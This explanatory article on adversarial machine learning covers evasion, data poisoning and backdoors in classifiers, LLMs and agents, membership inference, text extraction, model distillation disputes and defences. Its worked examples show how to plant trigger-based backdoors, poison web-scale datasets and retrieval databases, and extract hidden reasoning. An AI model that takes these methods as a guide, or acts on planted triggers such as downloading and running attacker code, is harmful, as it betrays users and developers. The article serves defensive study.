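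For a deployed system, a better limit on changes to the input would be based on what the attacker needs to preserve. Dalvi and colleagues took this approach in 2004 by penalising the spammer for every change to a message. Vassilev and colleagues describe newer methods for malware and network traffic that consider only changes that leave the program or traffic working. Such limits are harder to define than an ℓ∞ limit and differ between applications, so testing a defence under one gives little evidence of how well it would work under another.

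## How can an attacker corrupt a model through its training data or supply chain?

A poisoning attack changes the model itself, by corrupting its training data or altering its parameters directly, whereas an evasion attack changes only the model's input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers developed the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Developers today are more exposed because they train on unchecked text and pictures from millions of websites and often start from a model that someone else trained.

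### General damage, chosen targets and clean labels

Some attackers corrupt training data to make a model perform worse on everything. A spammer, for example, might fill junk mail with business words so that a filter trained on it blocks real invoices. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect such an attack because accuracy falls, but only after they have trained the model.

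Researchers who study general damage to language models use larger shares of poison than those who study backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean models, and measured how much worse the poisoned ones were at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

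Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues proved that under the usual smoothness assumptions a should be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured value of a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A developer therefore can't estimate the damage from the poisoned share alone.

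In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get a few chosen inputs wrong and everything else right. For example, a company might want a customer's spam filter to throw away a rival's bid. If the company can choose the labels, it can add several messages similar to the bid to the training data, marked "spam". Overall accuracy barely changes, so the usual tests don't reveal the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and cite an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs.

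An attacker often can't choose the labels on training data. Anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, for example, but antivirus programs decide whether it is labeled malicious. Clean-label poisoning works within this limit by using examples whose labels look correct even to a careful checker. In one method for images, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog labeled "dog" so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular picture of a cat. Training on the altered picture then shifts the network's decision boundary so that it classifies that cat as a dog.

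### A backdoor in a toy spam filter

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Unlike a targeted attack, it lets the attacker decide after training which inputs the model gets wrong. The linear spam filter with a threshold of 4, in which "prize" has weight 3 and "free" has weight 2, can show how one works.

1. An insider adds 50 adverts to a training set of 10,000 messages. Each contains "free", "prize" and the nonsense word "blorvex", and each has the label "not spam".
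2. At first "blorvex" has a weight of 0, so these adverts score 5 and the filter blocks them. According to their labels this is a mistake, so the loss is high.
3. Training could correct the mistake by lowering the weights of "free" and "prize", but then the filter would miss thousands of correctly labelled adverts. "Blorvex" appears nowhere else, so lowering its weight costs nothing. Training pushes it down to, say, −3.
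4. After deployment, an advert with "free" and "prize" still scores 5 and goes to the junk folder. With "blorvex" added it scores 2 and reaches the inbox.

Suppose the company now tests the filter on 2,000 new messages. None of them contains "blorvex", so the word's weight affects no score, and the filter is about as accurate as a clean one. Testing on a random tenth of the collected data wouldn't reveal the backdoor either. That tenth would include about five of the poisoned adverts, but because these are labelled "not spam", the test would count the filter as correct each time the backdoor worked.

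A suspicious engineer could still find this backdoor by reading the list of weights and noticing that a nonsense word counts heavily in a message's favour. This is harder in a large neural network, where the trigger's effect is typically spread over many parameters, none of which has an obvious meaning.

The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), worked in much the same way on images. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and that the classifier then gave the chosen label to any image with the patch. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

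An attacker can also plant a backdoor with clean labels. A spammer could send harmless newsletters containing "blorvex", which recipients would correctly mark as "not spam". This typically takes more poisoned examples than using incorrect labels. In the toy filter, this is because the newsletters' other words already lead to the right answer, so the loss is small and each newsletter changes the weight of "blorvex" only a little.

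### How poison gets into web-scale data

Many studies assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how someone would do it. They looked at collections such as LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures, with captions. Each developer has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. Meanwhile, some domain names expire, and anyone can buy one and serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address.

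Researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60 in 2023. To test what an attacker could do with few pictures, they replaced 1,000 in their own copy of the dataset, all from domains that were for sale for a total of $1,000. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. Attempts to get a harmless image flagged as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

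The team also bought some of the expired domains and monitored requests for pictures. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they sent only error messages. They then searched two of the collections for signs that someone had already used this attack, and found none.

An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. It copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will copy a given article and insert false text just before. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the false text even after they remove it from the live page.

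### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Developers first train a language model mostly on web text, which they call pretraining, and then fine-tune it, which they call post-training. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One used a trigger to make the model write gibberish. A website owner might use this attack to keep chatbots from using the site's text, much as some artists poison their own pictures. Another made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third needed no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a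 preference for one product over another. The fourth and most dangerous attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive standard safety training.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data can take many documents, because training sets grow with the model. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. At 1,680 tokens per document, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison.

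*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that, for at least one simple backdoor, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless.

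To measure this, the team used perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens in the passage, and p is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

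The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage because it determines how much work the attacker must do. An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but not 155,000. If the number stays the same as models grow, attacks may even become easier, since a larger training set takes in more of the web and gives the attacker more places to put the documents. The toy filter suggests why extra clean data helps so little. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them hardly changes what the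 model does when the trigger appears. But in another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened its effect.

In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that the result is more useful to defenders than to attackers. An attacker's main difficulty was always getting any chosen page into the training data, and an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. Defenders also have the advantage of inspecting the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poison.

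### Do the results carry over to harmful behaviour?

Souly and colleagues didn't put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they didn't show that the gibberish backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot. They also didn't test whether a few hundred pretraining documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found these behaviors harder to produce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Souly and colleagues' study makes a data-theft backdoor more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install one in a frontier model.

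The researchers did test a harmful backdoor in fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. However, an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into a company's fine-tuning data, which is usually private and more carefully checked than web text.

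Later work shows that a harmful backdoor planted in web text can survive into a finished product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% poison and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. As in the toy example, the poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tests.

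Hu and colleagues got the high success rate with far more poison than Souly and colleagues had used. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a rare string as the trigger with a smaller dose of about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in those documents. The agent then issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. That figure comes from a single training run, and they didn't try the more effective file-path trigger at that dose. An amount of poison that reliably makes a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish may therefore have very little effect on a finished agent when the planted behaviour is more complicated.

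It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a different attack, which makes a model prefer one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the effect. The two teams planted different behaviours, used different kinds of text and fine-tuned their models differently, so extending either trend to models hundreds of times larger would be risky.

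Graf and colleagues also estimated how often poison in a website's comment section would end up in a training set. They worked on stored copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, though most have no comment section and would take no effort. The attack is probably harder than this calculation suggests. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

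### Other entry points in the supply chain

Most organisations download a model rather than train one from scratch, then fine-tune it and connect it to their own documents. Each step depends on material from someone else.

Anyone who publishes a model for download can plant a backdoor in it first. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that answers the user normally but also sends out login credentials when it encounters an ordinary cue, such as a certain year in the system's date. Cleaning the input doesn't help unless the defender knows the cue. Fine-tuning on clean data may not help either, since Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers. Other backdoors are built into the network's architecture instead of its parameters.

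Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They add that few researchers have studied how feasible this is.

Many chatbots look up documents in a database and base their answers on what they find. An attacker who can add documents to the database can change the answers without altering the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each targeted question. Those documents contain false information, but planted documents could also hide instructions to the model. The poisoning takes effect immediately, but the owner can undo it by deleting the documents, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

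In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only their proposed parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. Suppose nine hospitals propose raising one parameter by 0.1, and a tenth, controlled by an attacker, proposes lowering it by 10. The average is (9 × 0.1 − 10)/10 = −0.91, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten hospitals proposed raising it. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can use such updates to ruin the model for everyone. The server never sees the hospitals' data, so it can't check whether an unusual update has a legitimate explanation.

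### Checking where data and models come from

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. Developers recalculate the code for each picture they download and discard the picture if the codes don't match. This stops split-view poisoning, and six of the ten collections in the study adopted it. The team also recommends guarding against last-minute edits to Wikipedia by copying articles in random order, or by holding back new edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

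Hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. By August 2022, about 183 million of the pictures in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded nearly half the collection, although the team found nothing malicious in the domains it sampled. Hashes also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

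Publishers can similarly protect model files with a digital signature, which proves that a file came from the holder of a certain key and hasn't changed since. A signature would reveal that someone at a supplier had altered the weights after signing, but not that the model had already learned a backdoor from poisoned web text. Signatures also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets in Carlini's study came with hashes, but nearly all third-party download tools ignored them.

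### Filtering data and limiting each participant's influence

Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method of filtering training data, which trains the model with and without each example and drops any example that lowers accuracy. This can catch poison meant to do general damage. It would miss the 50 adverts in the toy filter because they don't lower accuracy, and retraining a large language model for every document would take too much computation to be practical.

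Filters for web text mainly screen for poor quality, so they can miss well-written poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. They did not consider the difference significant. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in.

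Filtering is much harder when an attack needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. Suppose 250 are enough and the attacker plants 10,000. A filter that catches 97% of them still lets 300 through. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents in a collection of a billion, it discards ten million of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. In their most effective attack, the poison read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would have little to look for.

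In federated learning, the server can limit any one participant's influence by replacing the average with a more robust statistic. The median of the ten hospitals' proposals is 0.1, whatever the attacker sends. The server can also drop the highest and lowest proposals before averaging. These methods fail if the attacker controls enough participants, and a patient attacker can keep every update within the normal range and shift the model gradually over many rounds. They can also penalise honest participants. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients will send unusual updates, and dropping those updates makes the model worse for those patients. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can see only their sum, which protects privacy but rules out a simple median.

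### Finding and removing a backdoor

TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, was the largest test of backdoor detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes weight analysis as one of two main approaches. It looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect.

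Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach. The investigator tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change δ that turns many different inputs into one suspected label t. A simple version of the problem is:

minimise the average of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

A defender can look for a hidden trigger by searching, for each label, for a small change to the input that makes the model produce that label. The search optimizes two terms, one that rewards changes that produce the label and one that keeps them small. If a tiny patch makes the model label every picture "cat" while other labels need much larger patches, the patch may be a trigger. The search takes a lot of computing. It can also raise false alarms, because clean models can be fooled by small patches too. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary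 data, such as linking cows with grass. Finding one is still useful, because an attacker can exploit it even if nobody planted it.

Backdoors are even harder to detect in language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a topic or a turn in the conversation, with no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

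Newer methods try to narrow the search for triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to The Hacker News (2026), it extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and checks whether they cause patterns typical of a poisoned model. It then produces a ranked list of possible triggers, without needing to know what the backdoor does. The scanner doesn't work on proprietary models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of another method on a model with a known trigger. The top of the method's list contained words close to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could have used the list to decide where to look, but not to prove that anything was wrong.

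Defenders can also scan prompts for triggers while the model is in use. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports a test of four scanners on prompts for a backdoored model. One, a gibberish detector, flagged 70% of the prompts whose trigger was made of look-alike characters. The scanners detected almost none of the prompts whose trigger was an inserted word.

Even when defenders find a backdoor, they can't reliably remove it without harming the rest of the model. Reese and colleagues say current methods reduce the threat but leave defenders unsure whether the model is clean. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models come from, filtering, and monitoring the model in use. For agents, Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to check each command before it runs. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, because the agent can't do damage until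 it issues the harmful command.

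## What can an attacker learn or copy from a model in use?

Evasion and poisoning make a model give wrong answers. Other attacks extract information from a model that works as its developer intended. Every answer depends on the model's parameters, which retain traces of the training data. Some of these attacks aim to recover that data, and others to copy the model.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Signal | Victims |
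|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Queries, preferably with confidence scores | The model fits its training records better than new ones | People whose records are in the training data |
| Data reconstruction | Published statistics, or the model's parameters | Only certain records are consistent with the numbers | People whose records are in the training data |
| Extraction of memorised text | Queries to a language model | Some passages come out word for word | People named in the text, and copyright holders |
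| Model extraction | Queries, often in very large numbers | Each answer shows how the model behaves | The developer, and sometimes its customers |

An agent that follows hidden instructions can also leak private files, but those are files it can open, not data from its training.

### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference does the most harm when being in a dataset is itself sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. NIST traces the attack to work on genetic data by Homer's team, before researchers applied it to machine learning.

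In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because training makes the loss small on the training records. But the loss can also be low on other records that are easy for any model. For example, a spam filter will be confident about an advert for free prizes whether or not that advert was in its training data.

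In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate attack using shadow models, which they trained on data similar to the target's. Because they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could train a classifier to tell those records from new ones by the model's confidence scores. They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on 10,000 shopping records each. Its median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

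A later attack called LiRA asks about one record at a time. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence scores. The attacker then queries the target model and calculates a ratio:

Λ = p(score | record in training data) / p(score | record not in training data)

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 3.5 from the target is then about 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training data. An attacker who was 50% certain beforehand should now be about 73% certain.

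Large language models are harder targets. Shadow models of that size are expensive, so many researchers tried attacks that don't use them. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, describe those weaker attacks as brittle, with close to arbitrary success. They ran LiRA against language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training their shadow models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random training record above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

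Attacks that test whether a document was in a large model's pretraining data are unreliable, probably in part because the model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, among billions of others. Fine-tuning data should be more exposed, since there is less of it and training often repeats it, but attacks on it are also unreliable. In one test in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack had an AUC of 0.72. When set to wrongly flag 1% of records outside the training data, it correctly flagged 5.3% of those in it. If an attacker used it to check 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, it would flag 53 of those and 990 others, so about 95% of its positive results would be wrong.

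These are averages, though. An unusual record can leave a much clearer trace than a typical one, so a low AUC doesn't mean everyone in the data is safe.

### Reconstructing a record

Data reconstruction began with ordinary statistics. Suppose a clinic reports that three of its 20 employees have a certain illness, and a month later, after one of them has left, that two of 19 do. If nobody's health has changed, the two figures reveal, but only together, that the person who left has the illness. NIST credits Dinur and Nissim with the first attacks that recover individual records from many such figures, and reports that a large study of this risk led the US Census Bureau to adopt differential privacy in 2020.

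Reconstructing training records from a model usually takes more access or knowledge. Researchers have recovered records from some small networks, but they had access to the parameters. Another team showed that an attacker who already knew every other record in the training set could recover the remaining one. A weaker attack, called model inversion, produces a typical example of a class. This is fairly harmless if the class is "cat", but in a face-recognition system each class may be one person, so the example may show what that person looks like.

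### Getting memorised text out of a language model

A language model can reproduce parts of its training text exactly. A phone number follows no general rule, so training can lower the loss on it only by storing it in the parameters. Memorisation can also help a model perform well on new data. NIST cites a proof by Vitaly Feldman that a model sometimes has to memorise training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy.

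Most models choose each token at random according to its probability, so extracting a passage may take many attempts. If the model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 attempts. With a probability of 0.5 per token, an attacker would need about 10¹⁵ attempts. Researchers therefore now measure how many queries an extraction should take, as well as whether a single attempt succeeds.

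In 2021 Nicholas Carlini's team generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used membership inference to pick out 1,800 passages that it might have memorised. They confirmed that 604 appeared word for word in the training data, and some of these contained people's contact details. Developers later fine-tuned chatbots to answer questions instead of continuing text, which seemed to hide what the models had memorised. In 2023 Milad Nasr's team found a way to make ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant, and extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

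Extraction of copyrighted books is a more recent concern. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers reconstructed certain books almost completely from open-weight models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests of fourteen books on four commercial models. The researchers repeatedly asked each model to continue a book, which typically cost less than $1 per book with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases they got near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, but the output then often diverged from the book. They warn that fourteen books say little about memorisation in general. The web also contains many copies and quotations of famous books, which makes them an easier case than a private letter that appears only once.

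### From copying parameters to distillation

The toy spam filter is easy to copy if it reports its scores. An attacker who sends a message containing only "free" and gets a score of 2 learns that "free" has a weight of 2. Copying a filter with 10,000 words this way takes 10,000 queries. According to NIST, Florian Tramèr's team first showed attacks of this general kind on several online machine-learning services. If the filter reports only whether a message is spam, the attacker can't learn the weights this way, but Lowd and Meek's method from 2005 can still find a message that gets through.

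NIST cites proofs that an attacker cannot recover a neural network exactly from its answers, and that even finding a model that always gives the same answers as the original is computationally intractable in general. Attackers who can get near the hardware can use other methods, such as measuring its electromagnetic emissions. They can also use a copy as the substitute model in an evasion attack.

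Competitors rarely need an exact copy of a model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, since the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Distillation saves a lot of money. However, it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to a review of Chinese documents in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

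Illicit and permitted distillation use the same technique but differ in permission and concealment. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, typically through fake accounts.

The major providers' contracts forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Those contracts don't bind someone who buys saved answers from a third party, and it is less clear whether unauthorised distillation breaks any other US law. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, argues that copyright doesn't protect a model's answers, because they have no human author, and that answers anyone can buy are hard to call trade secrets. But one US appeals court treated using a bot to collect 43 million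 public insurance quotes as improper, so scale might matter.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The same month, Google disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed. Anthropic made further accusations in September. The table gives Anthropic's figures for each company.

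| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

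Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers saw Claude's answers and thought they came from Kimi or DeepSeek models. Some of these requests contained passwords and other confidential information, so if the account is right, ordinary users were victims as well as Anthropic.

Later that month OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software returns with the next request. The attackers moved the encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and asked a model there to write it out, which didn't require breaking the encryption. Independent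 researchers had used a similar method on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, so the weakness was real regardless of who exploited it. OpenAI hasn't published how often the attackers succeeded.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. When the US government made its own accusations in September, China's foreign ministry called them unfounded. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had not immediately responded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Chinese counter-claim that the US has "extensively distilled Chinese models".

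Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods, and details that matched the public profiles of staff, but it has not released the logs. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking its case to Moonshot. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers also complained about a lack of evidence for US claims against Kimi K3.

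*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, contains at least one error. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

There is better evidence that distillation from US models is widespread in China. A Reuters review published in The Straits Times covered more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, many of which openly describe using US models to produce training data. This makes the companies' accusations more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the alleged fake accounts or the numbers, or show how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model.

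The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that US developers also face complaints that they took others' work without permission. Music publishers, for example, are suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

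### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of the main defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee for the people in the data. It requires some randomness in training, so that the same data can lead to different models. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

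In other words, adding or removing one record can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

This limits every possible membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. By Bayes' rule, whatever the attacker sees can multiply the odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε. Suppose ε is 1 and an attacker starts at 50% certainty, or odds of 1 to 1. The odds can rise to at most e (about 2.718) to 1, which is a certainty of 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. In the LiRA example, a score of 3.5 gave the same ratio, but a score of 5 would have multiplied the odds by about 55 and made the attacker 98% certain. Training with ε = 1 rules out an increase that large.

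The most widely used method, DP-SGD, makes two changes to ordinary training. It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, so no record can move the parameters far. It then adds random noise to the total, which hides the effect of any one record. Its formal guarantee includes a second number, δ, a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

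Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each record, so it is weaker for information that appears in several records. If someone's phone number is in five records, the limit for all five together is e⁵, or about 148, and the attacker's certainty can rise from 50% to 99.3%. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with an illness. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

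The noise reduces accuracy, particularly on rare cases, because it obscures patterns that appear in only a few records. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with an ε of at most 2. Google found that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Many organisations choose a large ε to avoid this drawback. NIST notes that the 2020 US census used 19.61. In the worst case, that value lets an attacker multiply the odds by more than 300 million, which is almost no limit. Real leakage is probably far smaller, so NIST recommends auditing. The developer plants artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and measures how well an attack can detect them.

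### Deduplication, output limits and query monitoring

Deduplication, or removing repeated text before training, takes far fewer resources. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Deduplication also saves computing and needn't reduce accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee protection for text that appears only once, it can miss near-copies, and it doesn't prevent distillation.

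Developers can also limit what the model reveals by withholding confidence scores, blocking long passages that match known books, or showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures make attacks harder, but NIST describes membership inference attacks that need only the final label, and the encrypted-reasoning attacks got around a limit of this kind. The limits also hinder honest users, such as a researcher who needs the confidence scores or a programmer who wants the full reasoning to find out why an answer is wrong.

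The US agencies also recommend a more covert limit, altering answers slightly when a provider suspects distillation. This makes the stolen data less useful, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why. In another setting, Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for safeguards in its Fable 5 model that users couldn't see (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could release them sooner and target them more narrowly, and called this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

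Query monitoring is the main defence against large-scale distillation. Limiting requests per account does little, because attackers spread their requests over many accounts. In the OpenAI case, 16,000 suspicious requests came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each. For one Moonshot operation, Anthropic's figures work out to about 56 requests per account over ten days. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

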